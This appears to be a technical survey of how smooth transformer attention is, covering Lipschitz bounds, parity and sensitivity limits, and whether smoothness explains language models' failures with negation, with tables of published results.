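For one attention layer, Cole and colleagues give a formula for the exponent h, up to a logarithmic factor in the bound. The formula depends on ‖A‖ and on two numbers, α and β, chosen so that the share of token vectors longer than r is at most α exp(−r²/β). If all three equal 1, h is 1/21, and halving the bound on the output requires an input distance about 2.1 million times smaller. The W1 distance for a deletion shrinks like 1/n, so the text would have to be about two million times longer. Cole and colleagues note that their exponent may not be the best possible, and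 for deeper transformers they prove only that some positive exponent exists. They leave out layer normalisation, which makes the map discontinuous if it is used without ε.

### Transformers built or trained to have small constants

Dividing a layer's output by the layer's Lipschitz bound gives it a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. For texts of varying length, the divisor would have to be the mean-field bound, and Castin and colleagues warn that this would severely weaken the layer on short inputs. They consider dividing by the bound in Theorem 3.3 more promising when the length is fixed, as in many image models.

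A more selective method changes the attention formula. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, use the same matrix A for scores and values and subtract the attention output instead of adding it:

new x = x − η · (weighted average of Ay over the tokens y)

The weighted average is the gradient of a convex function of x, so each update is a step of gradient descent with step size η. As x moves, the average changes at a rate equal to the variance of Ay under the attention weights. This variance never exceeds the largest value of |Ay|². If η is at most 2 divided by that value, the update cannot enlarge a change in x.

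For example, with tokens at −1 and 1, a query at 0 and A = 1, the variance is 1. The output of ordinary attention with a residual connection therefore changes at a rate of 2 as the query moves. Subtracting the attention output instead, with η = 1, gives a rate of 0.

This design guarantees a constant of 1 for changes in the query, at any depth. For changes in the context, including deletions, the paper proves only that the W1 constant is finite. It also proves that such transformers can approximate any numerical function on a bounded set, provided the function has constant 1 in the query and a chosen constant C in the context. This theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will produce them.

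In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models with constrained Lipschitz constants. They capped the norms of the weight matrices after every training step, removed layer normalisation and divided attention scores by k instead of √k. In a model with N layers, they also replaced x + block(x) with a weighted average that gives block(x) a weight of 1/N. If each block has constant 1, this average has constant at most 1, whereas the ordinary sum can double the constant with each block.

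The table shows how often their models with 145 million parameters predicted the next token of internet text correctly.

| Enforced Lipschitz bound | Accuracy, per cent | Training tokens, billions |
|---|---|---|
| None, standard model | 39.4 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5 | 0.7 |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5 | 2.8 |

The Lipschitz-bounded model needed a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text to match the standard model. But on a smaller task, a three-layer model trained on Shakespeare with a bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29, better than the 1.47 of a published six-layer model. Newhouse and colleagues caution that the six-layer model may not have been carefully tuned.

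The results on internet text show that keeping a product of layer bounds small reduces accuracy, but not that accurate language models must have enormous true constants. In the model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴, the largest entry in any internal vector was 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, compared with 148,480 in the standard model. Newhouse and co-workers conclude that the constrained model operates far from the worst case.

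A bound of 10 also would not force a model to keep its answer after a one-word edit. The researchers measure distance by the largest root-mean-square change at any position, so the distance does not shrink as the text gets longer. They cap the input vectors at a root mean square of 1, so replacing one token can move the input by up to 2. The bound then allows the final scores to move by up to 20. The scale of those scores is also a choice. Dividing them all by 10 would lower the bound from 10 to 1 without changing which token scores highest, because the gaps between candidates would shrink by the same factor.

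Yudin and colleagues tried a milder constraint. During training they penalised the attention patterns that make softmax sensitive, without enforcing a limit on the whole network. They tested an image model on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, under an attack that could change each colour value by up to 4/255. One version of the penalty raised accuracy under attack from 13.1 to 18.9 per cent but lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.1 to 88.8 per cent. Another raised accuracy under attack to 15.5 per cent without lowering ordinary accuracy. The first version pushes attention towards either one token or an even spread, while the second lets it spread more freely over several tokens. The second version cannot be applied directly to masked attention, because the first tokens have too few others to attend to.

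In image classification, the networks with the strongest robustness guarantees do not use attention. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer that provably withstands perturbations as large as those convolutional networks can. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends such guarantees to image models with billions of parameters, and its designers left out attention because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

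## When one token decides the answer in a long text

The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an odd or an even number of ones. "0110" has even parity, and changing any one bit makes it odd. Parity is hard for a smooth model because each bit carries only 1/n of the mass of an n-bit text, yet always decides the answer. Hahn (2019) points out in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that evaluating nested negations is also a parity problem, since it amounts to finding out whether their number is odd or even.

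### The 1/n limit

Hahn proves that changing any one symbol except the last in an n-symbol input moves the model's output at the last position by at most a constant divided by n. The result covers unmasked attention with a fixed number of layers and no layer normalisation.

Suppose every attention score lies between −S and S. A token gets the most attention when its own score is S and all the others are −S. Its weight is then

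exp(2S) / (exp(2S) + n − 1)

which is less than exp(2S)/(n − 1). In the first layer only the vector at position i differs between the two inputs, so the output at any other position moves by an amount of order 1/n. At position i itself, the residual connection passes on the full change. The next layer therefore receives one vector that has moved by a fixed amount and n − 1 vectors that have moved by order 1/n. Averaging them gives a change of order 1/n again, and the same pattern repeats at every layer.

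Hahn's printed proof includes the changes in the vectors being averaged but omits the changes in the attention weights. The missing terms are also of order 1/n, because the changed token has a weight of at most exp(2S)/(n − 1) both before and after the edit, and the scores between the other tokens change only by order 1/n.

This is the W1 argument in another form. Substituting one token moves the text by a W1 distance of order 1/n, and the distance stays of order 1/n after each layer. The factor exp(2S) also matches the exponential in the mean-field bound of Castin and colleagues. Because of this factor, the limit may take effect only in very long texts. With S = 5, one token can still hold 96 per cent of the attention among 1,000 tokens.

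For parity, the result limits a transformer's confidence. Hahn considers random strings that may end only after an even number of 1s, and has a model predict the next symbol or the end of the string. As the strings get longer, a transformer's predictions become no better than if it ignored the context. A recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a stored state, has no such limit because its state can flip with every 1. Hahn could not show that transformers must also get the answer wrong. Proving that they cannot evaluate logical formulas with perfect accuracy would settle a long-open problem in computational complexity.

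### Exact solutions with vanishing confidence

A transformer can in fact compute parity correctly at every length. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built one by hand with two layers. Let k be the number of ones, and let n count the bits plus an extra token from which the model reads the answer. The first layer attends equally to all tokens, which gives k/n. Its feed-forward network compares k/n with each token's position and leaves a mark of size 1/n at position k only. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones, and the difference between them shows where the mark is. When n is even, the final score is

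± 2 tanh(c) / n²

with a plus sign if k is odd. The constant c sets how strongly the two heads favour their positions. For n = 100 the score is smaller than 0.0002, so the model gives the right answer a probability of at most 50.005 per cent.

Chiang and Cholak also studied the task of deciding whether a string's first symbol is a 1. Their transformer gives that symbol a score of c and all other tokens a score of 0. In a second version, they multiplied the scores by the logarithm of n, which turns exp(c) into n when c = 1. The table compares the two versions.

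| n | Weight on first symbol | Probability of right answer, % | Weight with scaled scores | Probability with scaled scores, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.232 | 52.9 | 0.526 | 56.5 |
| 100 | 0.027 | 50.3 | 0.503 | 56.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 50.03 | 0.500 | 56.2 |

Scaling the attention scores violates Hahn's assumption that they have a fixed limit. The attention weight on the first symbol then no longer shrinks towards zero, and larger output weights can raise the probability as close to 100 per cent as desired.

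Layer normalisation without the constant ε also avoids Hahn's limit, because it enlarges any nonzero score to a fixed size. If the last layer holds a score s, its negative and 14 zeros, normalisation turns s into 2.83 whether s was 0.0002 or a million times smaller. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁵, a score of 0.0002 becomes only 0.063, and the result again shrinks as the text grows. Models in use include ε, so Hahn's limit still applies to them.

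Training transformers was less successful than building them by hand. Chiang and Cholak could not get a transformer to learn parity with any settings they tried. Transformers did learn the first-symbol task, but those trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing on strings of length 1,000, whereas those with scaled attention scores were perfect. Scaling also raised the BLEU score of a translation model from 11.4 to 12.4 when it was trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones. Scaling made no difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths.

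Parity is hard to learn partly because the hand-built solution relies on a single weight of exactly 1 to carry the count k. If that weight were 1.01, a string with 100 ones would put the mark at position 101, and the answer would be wrong. Chiang and Cholak found that the loss oscillates rapidly as this weight varies, so gradient descent has little chance of finding the right value.

### Average sensitivity and sharp minima

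Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, argue that the 1/n bounds understate what transformers can do. The bounds make the first-symbol task look as hard as parity, since changing one symbol can change the answer in both, yet transformers learn the first-symbol task easily. The limit hardly matters at the lengths used in such experiments. Among 30 tokens, for example, a token with a score of 5 gets 84 per cent of the attention if the rest score 0.

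Hahn and Rofin instead ask how many symbols matter at once. With bits written as −1 and 1, the average sensitivity of a function f is the average over all strings x of

¼ Σᵢ |f(x) − f(x with bit i flipped)|²

If f also takes only the values −1 and 1, this is the average number of bits whose flip changes the answer.

| Function | 3 bits | 101 bits | Growth with n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 3 | 101 | n |
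| Majority (which bit is more common) | 1.5 | 8.0 | √n |
| First symbol | 1 | 1 | constant |
| Mean of the bits | 0.33 | 0.0099 | 1/n |

If no bit could move the output by more than c/n, the average sensitivity would be at most c²/(4n), which excludes every function in the table except the mean. Hahn and Rofin prove a looser bound, which requires the weights or the amplification by layer normalisation to grow with input length only if the average sensitivity grows faster than about √n. The bound therefore requires this growth for parity but not for majority or the first-symbol task.

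Their main theorem shows that a model whose output is highly sensitive to its input must also be sensitive to small changes in its weights. Sharpness is the average squared change in a model's output when all its weights receive a tiny random change. For a sufficiently wide model with outputs of −1 and 1, the sharpness on long inputs is at least the average sensitivity divided by the input length n, minus a term that shrinks as the model gets wider. For parity, this lower bound is close to 1, the squared error of a model that always outputs 0. The bound holds however small the random change to the weights is, provided the input is long enough. For the other three functions, the lower bound falls to zero or below.

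They tested this by training transformers on all four functions at lengths from 4 to 30, then measuring sharpness by adding random noise to the trained weights. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose for the other three. In runs on parity with 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero.

Transformers also tend toward low-sensitivity functions when they label inputs they weren't trained on. Hahn and Rofin trained them on some of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, labelled by a random function, and had them label the rest. The resulting functions had lower average sensitivity than the original functions, and it was lowest when the models had trained on the fewest strings. New transformers trained on the resulting functions also ended in flatter minima than those trained on the original functions.

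These theorems cover unmasked attention and very long inputs, and they describe where solutions lie without proving that training fails to find them. Sensitivity can also seem to explain a failure that has another cause. In the path-star task, a model sees a star-shaped graph and the end node of one arm, and must write out that arm from the centre. After standard training, the model can only guess which arm to take. Frydenlund had earlier conjectured that the task is hard because the answer depends on a single token, but *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) reports little experimental support for this. Masking some of the correct tokens that the model sees during training was enough to make small versions of the task learnable. Without masking, the model could predict most of the arm by looking up one edge at a time, so it got almost no practice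 at choosing the arm.

### Writing out the steps

Parity becomes much easier if the model writes down the parity so far after each bit. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1 it writes 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new entry depends on two tokens, the previous entry and the next bit, so its average sensitivity is 2 for strings of any length. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness stayed low with this method even for strings of about 300 bits.

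*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer in which each head gives all its attention to the token with the highest score. The paper proves that the number of written steps this transformer needs to compute parity grows at least in proportion to the number of bits. With fewer steps, it would be possible to fix part of the input so that every written step and the final answer stay the same whatever the remaining bits are. This can't happen if the transformer computes parity correctly, because flipping any remaining bit changes the answer.

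In experiments on strings of up to 500 bits, ordinary training succeeded when the written steps included at least about every third running parity. Filler dots in place of the steps helped much less, even when the dots far outnumbered the bits. So the benefit comes mainly from the intermediate results, not from the extra tokens.

However, written steps do not remove the 1/n limit. To write the next entry, the model must still find one particular bit among n tokens, as in the first-symbol task. A head in the simplified model can do this at any length because it gives that bit a weight of 1, but a softmax head with bounded scores can't.

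Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, work out the limit for masked attention with rotary positions. The output at position i averages over i tokens, so each weight there is at most a constant divided by i. In a model with L layers, changing one token before the last moves the final output by at most

C · (ln n)^(L − 1) / n

The logarithms arise because early tokens influence many later positions, which in turn influence the last one. Suppose each layer only averages all tokens so far. In a text of 1,000 tokens, changing the first token by 1 moves the last output by 0.001 after one layer, 0.0075 after two and 0.029 after three. Qiao and colleagues use the same construction to show that the bound has the best possible growth rate.

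Qiao and colleagues conclude that one fixed transformer cannot do arithmetic on inputs of every length while keeping a fixed margin between the scores of its best and second-best next tokens. Changing a single digit changes the correct result, but on a long enough input it can't move the scores by as much as the margin. This holds even if the model writes out its reasoning. The transformer in the proof has no layer normalisation, and its scores do not grow with input length. They also prove that a system of transformers with an external memory and simple tools does not have this limit, because it can work on a short piece of the problem at a time.

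### Long inputs that the model cannot tell apart

Later layers could in principle enlarge a small difference of order 1/n, but rounding can erase it first. In bf16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so if 0.001 is added to 1, the result rounds back to 1.

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, studied this loss when the last token is repeated, which makes the text one token longer. Causal masking leaves the earlier outputs unchanged, so only the final outputs of the two texts need to be compared. By the formula for an insertion, the change is proportional to the extra token's attention weight, which is of order 1/n when the scores are bounded. The two final outputs therefore become arbitrarily close as the text grows.

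The proof assumes that the influence of word positions fades with distance, and the result can fail without this assumption. For example, if a one-place shift turns the scores 1, 0, 1, 0, … into 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the absolute differences between the old and new attention weights add up to 0.92 at any even length.

Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B. They asked the model to count the ones in a string of ones, then added another 1 to the string. At about 50 digits, the difference between the two final representations was already near the limit of machine precision. The difference shrank more slowly when the earlier digits varied at random. In a copying task, placing a comma after every third digit kept the representations well apart.

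Gemini 1.5, a frontier model at the time, was asked for the last element of a long run of ones followed by a single 0. It began to wrongly answer "one" when the sequence reached about 300 elements. It did much better when the 0 came first. A hint that the answer was not necessarily a 1 also helped considerably, so the model had not always lost the information about the 0.

Barbero and colleagues explain the advantage of early tokens by counting the routes through which a token can reach the final output. With masked attention, three layers and 100 tokens, the first token has 5,050 routes and the last has one. Their bound multiplies the attention weights along each route and adds up the results. Because it treats those weights as fixed, it ignores how an edit changes where the model attends, so it is not a true upper bound on sensitivity.

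### Attention to the first token as a damper

Trained models often reduce the influence of single words more than text length alone would. If a head gives 80 per cent of its attention to the start token, the other tokens share 20 per cent, so a change in any of their value vectors has a fifth of the effect it would have if the start token received no attention. The start token's value vector is usually small, so such a head adds little to the output.

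*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports that, in the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token at least 80 per cent of their attention on average was 46 per cent in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73 per cent in the 70-billion model and 78 per cent in the 405-billion model. The paper also reports that small models trained on passages of 128 tokens developed almost no such heads, while those trained on longer passages developed many, although all reached similar losses.

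The researchers tested the damping directly by giving Gemma 7B a paragraph about Shakespeare and replacing "greatest" with "best". The change spread much further through the token vectors when they removed the start token. The comparison uses only one pair of prompts, and removing the start token can disrupt a model in other ways, so it doesn't show how much damping occurs in general.

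## Adding "not" and other edits that reverse meaning

BERT fills in blanks in text, and its top answer was "dog" for both "A beagle is a type of …" and "A beagle is not a type of …". Kassner and Schütze (2019) report this example in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*. Vuckovic and colleagues later suggested that this might happen because attention is too smooth to respond properly to one added word.

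### The original experiment

Kassner and Schütze took LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank statements of fact, and inserted "not" or another negation by hand into its templates and questions. This gave them 42,867 negated sentences. They ran five models on both versions and measured the share of pairs with the same top answer. They also measured the rank correlation, which is 1 if a model ranks all possible answers in the same order for both sentences. The table covers their largest group, 20,006 facts from Wikidata.

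| Model | Rank correlation | Same top answer, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 0.91 | 46.6 |
| ELMo | 0.96 | 78.6 |
| ELMo, larger training text | 0.96 | 89.4 |
| BERT-base | 0.87 | 52.1 |
| BERT-large | 0.85 | 45.0 |

The correct answers to a statement and its negation should not overlap, so high values are a bad sign. The rankings barely changed, but BERT-large gave a different top answer for more than half of these facts. For example, it completed "Lexus is owned by …" with "Toyota" and "Lexus is not owned by …" with "Ferrari".

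The two ELMo models, which are recurrent networks without attention, had the highest agreement. The smoothness of attention can't explain their results, so this kind of failure must have at least one other cause.

### The regularity mismatch hypothesis

Vuckovic and colleagues argue that adding "not" changes the meaning of a sentence drastically but its tokens only slightly, so by Proposition 18 the attention output can't move very far. If the vectors with and without "not" end up close together, the final scoring step, often a linear classifier, can't separate them, and the model gives the same answer for both sentences. They use the term "regularity mismatch" for this gap between a correct answer that changes abruptly and a model output that changes smoothly. They think the same smoothness helps when the input contains errors.

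They offered this as a hypothesis and did not test it. They suggested using the theory to predict how far apart a model's vectors for a sentence and its negation should be, and left that work to others. They also acknowledged that the constants in their bounds may be large in practice.

### Distances for negations, swaps and paraphrases

If each word and the blank count as one token, the beagle sentence has seven tokens and its negation has eight. The insertion formula gives W1 = D/8, where D is the average distance from "not" to the seven original tokens. Replacing "beagle" with "poodle" moves the text by one seventh of the distance between those two nouns.

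We can compare edits without choosing a particular model's vectors by setting the distance between any two different words to 1 and ignoring capitalization. W1 is then the share of the mass that has to move.

| First text | Second text | W1 | Effect on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beagle is a type of … | A beagle is not a type of … | 0.13 | Reversed |
| A beagle is a type of … | A poodle is a type of … | 0.14 | Another breed, same answer |
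| A beagle is a type of … | Every animal that belongs to the beagle breed is a … | 0.64 | Almost none |
| The old bridge is safe | The old bridge is dangerous | 0.20 | Reversed |
| The old bridge is safe | The old bridge is sound | 0.20 | Almost none |
| The old bridge is safe | The old bridge is not dangerous | 0.33 | Almost none |
| Dog bites man | Man bites dog | 0 | Roles exchanged |

This distance does not reflect how much the meaning changes. The long paraphrase is about five times as far from the original as the negation is. Adding "not" or replacing "safe" with its antonym changes the meaning. Doing both roughly restores it but moves the text further from the original. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) describes a benchmark, SemAntoNeg, built on such combinations.

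More realistic vectors would put "safe" close to "sound", but antonyms tend to occur in similar contexts, so "dangerous" may be close too. Including word positions separates the last pair in the table but does not bring the long paraphrase closer to the original.

Trained encoders, which turn a whole text into one vector, behave similarly. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) compared instructions with reversed versions and with faithful rewrites. Of all the different words in each pair, about 72 per cent appeared in both texts for the reversals and about 6 per cent for the rewrites. In all 180 comparisons, covering nine encoder configurations, the rewrite moved the vector 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as the reversal did. An instruction to "withhold the study drug" and its reversal, which replaced "withhold" with "administer", had a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means that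 the vectors point in the same direction.

When Frias compared reversals and rewrites with similar word overlap, however, the reversals moved the vectors further in 29 of 36 comparisons. These encoders responded to the change in meaning, but the amount of new wording usually had a larger effect. The test set is small, with ten pairs for each combination of meaning and overlap.

### Why the upper bound does not force the outputs together

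The hypothesis relies on Proposition 18 to show that the outputs are close. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the proposition's constant was 29.6. If "not" is at an average distance of 1 from the other seven tokens, W1 is 1/8 and the bound allows the output to move by 3.7. No two outputs in that example can be more than 2 apart, so the bound excludes nothing. The bound is far looser for trained BERT, because the exponential factor in the mean-field constant exceeds 10⁸⁶.

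Under the exact insertion formula, if a head gives "not" a score of 3 and the other seven tokens a score of 0, "not" receives 74 per cent of the attention. The head's output then moves 74 per cent of the way from its old value to the value vector of "not". In a text of 1,000 tokens, the same scores would give "not" only 2 per cent of the attention. The limit of order 1/n could therefore matter for a single "not" in a long document, but it matters less in the beagle sentence, which has only eight tokens.

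An explanation based on smoothness therefore needs a measurement showing that the outputs are close. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) found that its method for distinguishing negated sentences from those altered in other ways worked less well on longer sentences. This fits the 1/n effect, though longer sentences may also be harder for other reasons.

### Why close outputs can still give different answers

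Let h be the final vector at the blank in the original sentence and h′ the final vector in the negated one. The readout, the last step of the model, gives each possible answer a score by taking the dot product of h with a vector of weights for that answer. Let u be the weights for "dog" and v the weights for "horse". The lead of "dog" over "horse" is

lead(h) = (u − v) · h

and adding "not" changes it by at most

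|lead(h′) − lead(h)| ≤ |u − v| · |h′ − h| ≤ |u − v| · L · W1

where L is a Lipschitz constant for the whole computation up to the final vector. "Horse" can't overtake "dog" if the original lead is greater than the right-hand side.

The lead equals the difference between the two words' published log-probabilities, because log-probabilities differ by the same amounts as the scores. BERT-large assigned "dog" a log-probability of −0.1, or a probability of about 90 per cent. "Horse" was not among the top three, so its log-probability was at most −4.1 and the lead was at least 4.0. After "not" was added, "dog" had −0.2, or about 82 per cent, and "horse" had −3.8, a lead of 3.6. The edit reduced the lead by at least a tenth but left "dog" well ahead. This could be because h′ was close to h, which is the regularity mismatch, but it could instead be because u − v was short or because h moved in a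 direction that hardly affects the lead.

How much the distance between h and h′ affects the scores also depends on the readout weights. If we divide all final vectors by 1,000 and multiply all readout weights by 1,000, the vectors are a thousand times closer together, but every score stays the same. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) use the same argument in *Pay attention to your loss* to show that any ordinary neural classifier can be rescaled to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 without changing its decisions. They also prove that a function with constant 1 can separate any two classes perfectly if there is a gap between them. They trained a network with constant 1 to 99.96 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which requires a very irregular boundary between the classes.

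A smooth model might output 0.001 for a sentence and −0.001 for its negation, with the sign determining the answer. Multiplying these outputs by 10,000 gives scores of 10 and −10, which the logistic function converts to probabilities of 99.995 and 0.005 per cent. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) notes that two outputs can be arbitrarily close and still lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary.

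Large readout weights also magnify every other change in the same direction. If replacing "safe" with "sound" also moved the output from 0.001 to −0.001, the readout would reverse that answer too. A model with more coordinates can avoid this. Suppose a paraphrase moves only the first coordinate, by 5, and "not" moves only the second, by 0.01. A readout with weights 0 and 1,000 changes its score by 10 for the negation and by 0 for the paraphrase, even though the paraphrase moves the vector 500 times as far. This requires a direction in which "not" has a consistent effect and harmless edits have little effect.

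Several studies have found such a direction or other clear traces of negation:

- *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined a model that matches texts with images. Adding "not" to the name of a concept moved the text vector by 31 per cent of its length, and the shifts for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The paper attributes the failure to the way the model compares texts with images, since the text vectors do contain the negation.
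- *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models* (2024) trained classifiers to detect "not" in a sentence from the vector of one other token, using 40,000 sentences with "not" and 40,000 without. The traces were stronger in words that the negation applies to than in other words at the same distance from it.
- *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports nearly perfect detection of "not" from the early layers of language models.

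These results show that smoothing has not erased the negation, but the models may still use negation incorrectly, because detecting "not" is easier than choosing the right answer.

### Edits of similar size with larger effects

As a check on their rank correlations, Kassner and Schütze compared predictions for pairs such as "Einstein born in …" and "Newton born in …", which differ in one word. In all but two groups of facts, these predictions were significantly less alike than those for a sentence and its negation. This contradicts the idea that the network is too smooth to respond to "not", because it should then respond just as weakly to other edits that move the text about as far.

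Kassner and Schütze also placed a misleading word and a question mark in front of a sentence. With "Pigeon? A beagle is a type of …", BERT-large's probability for "dog" fell from about 90 to 27 per cent, and "pigeon" rose to 25 per cent. If all words are 1 apart, this edit has a W1 of 0.22, compared with 0.13 for "not". Adding "Kiev?" to a sentence about a man born in Moscow lowered the probability of "Moscow" from 30 to 0.2 per cent and raised "Kiev" to almost 100 per cent. They chose these words from the model's own highly ranked wrong answers, so the effects are probably larger than those of typical words. But the examples show that an edit of about this size could change the network's output greatly.

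Adding "not" sometimes had a large effect, but in the wrong direction. The probability of "Plato" rose from 22 per cent after "Platonism is named after …" to 79 per cent after "Platonism is not named after …". The probability of "fly" rose from 61 per cent after "Birds can" to 74 per cent after "Birds cannot". Excessive smoothness can't explain the Platonism result, because the output moved a long way.

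### Explanations based on training and test design

Kassner and Schütze suspected that the models failed because negated sentences are much rarer than positive ones in training text. They trained a new BERT-base on equal numbers of artificial positive and negative sentences, such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". The model got about 90 per cent of the training sentences right but only 20 per cent of new ones, with the same scores for positive and negative sentences, so balancing the data was not enough. When they trained BERT further to label sentences as true or false, it reached 100 per cent on new sentences, even though adding or removing one "not" was the only difference between a true sentence and a false one.

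Other training methods reduced the errors without changing the architecture. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, gave BERT-base a statement followed by its negation and trained it to lower the probability of the original answer in the negation. On negated LAMA, the model still gave the original answer for just under 4 per cent of sentences on average, down from 9 per cent. Its accuracy on the positive sentences stayed about the same.

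Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, caution that a model can do well on negated LAMA by answering at random when a prompt contains a negation. They also used CondaQA, which pairs each question with a passage and three edited versions of it. One edit paraphrases the negated sentence, one changes what the negation applies to, and one removes the negation. A model must keep its answer after some edits and change it after others. After they first trained RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, to recognise when a sentence had been negated or had lost its negation, the share of questions it answered correctly for all four passages rose from 2.4 to 17.6 per cent.

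These results show that the architecture does not make the failure inevitable. Smoothness could still have contributed to it in the original models, because training changes the weights and may have raised the models' Lipschitz constants.

The blank-filling test also makes failure look more common than it is. Many words can follow "A robin is not a …", so *What BERT is not* (2019) does not score accuracy on such sentences. If a model gave "bird" 5 per cent and divided the other 95 per cent equally among 100 words, "bird" would still be its top answer. This doesn't explain the beagle answer, where "dog" kept about 82 per cent. The paper took its sentences from a 1983 study that measured a brain response to unexpected words in people. That response did not adjust to negation either, and people's brains still responded to "bird" as an expected word after "A robin is not a".

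In *Context Matters*, Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) argue that a bare sentence such as "Birds cannot …" gives a model too little context, since someone might say it about ostriches. They supplied the context, as in "Jessica is an architect who doesn't like to sail. However, she does like to …". All but two of the models tested repeated the verb less often after a negated sentence than after a positive one.

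However, their positive and negative sentences differed in more than the negation. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (Kletz, Amsili and Candito, 2023) introduced pairs that differ only in the negation. Of the four models tested, only RoBERTa-large came reasonably close to the expected behaviour, while BERT-base was mostly insensitive to the negation. RoBERTa-large uses the same kind of attention as BERT-large but was trained differently, so attention alone is again an unlikely cause of this insensitivity.

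### Measurements that could test the hypothesis

A direct test would use sentences that a model gets wrong after "not" is added. The table lists measurements that could distinguish excessive smoothness from other causes of these errors.

| Measurement | Supports the hypothesis | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the wrong answer's original lead with \|u − v\| · \|h′ − h\| | The lead is larger | The lead is smaller |
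| Make other edits with the same W1 | The output moves as little as for "not" | The output moves much further |
| Lengthen the change from h to h′ | The correct answer appears | The wrong answer gains |
| Train a new readout on the unchanged vectors | It fails on new sentences | It chooses correctly on new sentences |

The first comparison shows whether the final vector moved far enough to change the answer if it had moved in the best direction. It needs no upper bound on the Lipschitz constant because it uses the measured movement. Extending the change in the same direction would then show whether that direction was right. For "Platonism is not named after …", a slightly longer step would probably make "Plato" even more likely.

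The new readout needs to be tested on sentences with unfamiliar subjects and answers, because a readout with hundreds of weights can memorise a small set of examples. It should also give the same answer after a paraphrase. If it succeeds, the final vectors contain enough information and the original readout caused the error. If it fails while a readout from an earlier layer succeeds, later layers have lost the information or stored it in a form that a linear readout can't use. Comparing the Lipschitz constants of these later layers with those of a model that handles the same sentences correctly would show whether smoothness is a plausible reason for the loss.

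## What trained models do with negation

In 2025 and 2026, several groups measured how trained models respond to an added negation. They compared the final vectors for a sentence and its negation, traced the effect of "not" through the layers of language models, and counted how often the answer changed. None of these studies measured a Wasserstein distance, but their results are relevant to the regularity mismatch because adding "not" is a small edit in all of them, and some also tested other small edits.

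### How far a negation moves a sentence vector

Search software compares the vectors that text encoders produce for whole texts, usually by cosine similarity. For vectors of length 1, this corresponds to a straight-line distance:

distance = √(2 − 2 × cosine similarity)

A similarity of 0.95 looks like near-identity, but it means a distance of 0.32, almost a third of the length of either vector.

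*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a close paraphrase about a polar bear study. Across nine encoders, similarity to the original ranged from 0.93 to 0.97 for the negation and from 0.82 to 0.95 for the paraphrase. The negation scored higher than the paraphrase in eight encoders and tied with it in the ninth.

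Cao then used sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether this negation or the second sentence was closer to the original. The table gives averages over eight encoders.

| Human rating of the pair | Negation closer than the second sentence, per cent |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 99.3 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 51.6 |
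| 0.8 to 1 | 22.8 |

The encoders therefore place a sentence's negation about as close to it as a sentence that people rate between 0.6 and 0.8, meaning roughly the same statement with some details changed. Cao points out that this scale mainly covers topic and leaves out negation. Training an encoder on such ratings does little to move a sentence far from its negation, no matter how large a change its attention layers could produce.

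High similarities also have to be judged against each encoder's own range. The E5 encoders gave similarities of at least 0.6 even to pairs that people had rated as unrelated.

### Matching texts with sounds

Some encoders place texts in the same space as sounds or pictures. To answer a text query, the software picks the recording whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the query's vector. Closeness between vectors matters more here than in an ordinary classifier, which can magnify a tiny difference with large readout weights. A recording's vector has length 1, so if the query vector moves by 0.1, no score can change by more than 0.1. A move of that size can reverse the order of two recordings only if their scores were less than 0.2 apart.

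Kuan and Lee (2026), in *The Sound of Absence*, tested five versions of CLAP, a model that matches texts with sounds, and WAVE-7B, a newer model built on a multimodal language model. Each of their 1,000 queries named two sounds to include and one to exclude, in the form "P, with no Y". They compared each query with its affirmative version, "P, with Y", and with a version in which they had replaced one of the wanted sounds. Their measure is the ratio

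(1 − similarity to the affirmative version) / (1 − similarity to the version with a replaced sound)

The ratio averaged 0.30 for CLAP and 0.12 for WAVE-7B. For unit vectors, 1 minus the cosine similarity is half the squared distance, so the ratios of distances are roughly the square roots of these numbers, 0.55 and 0.35.

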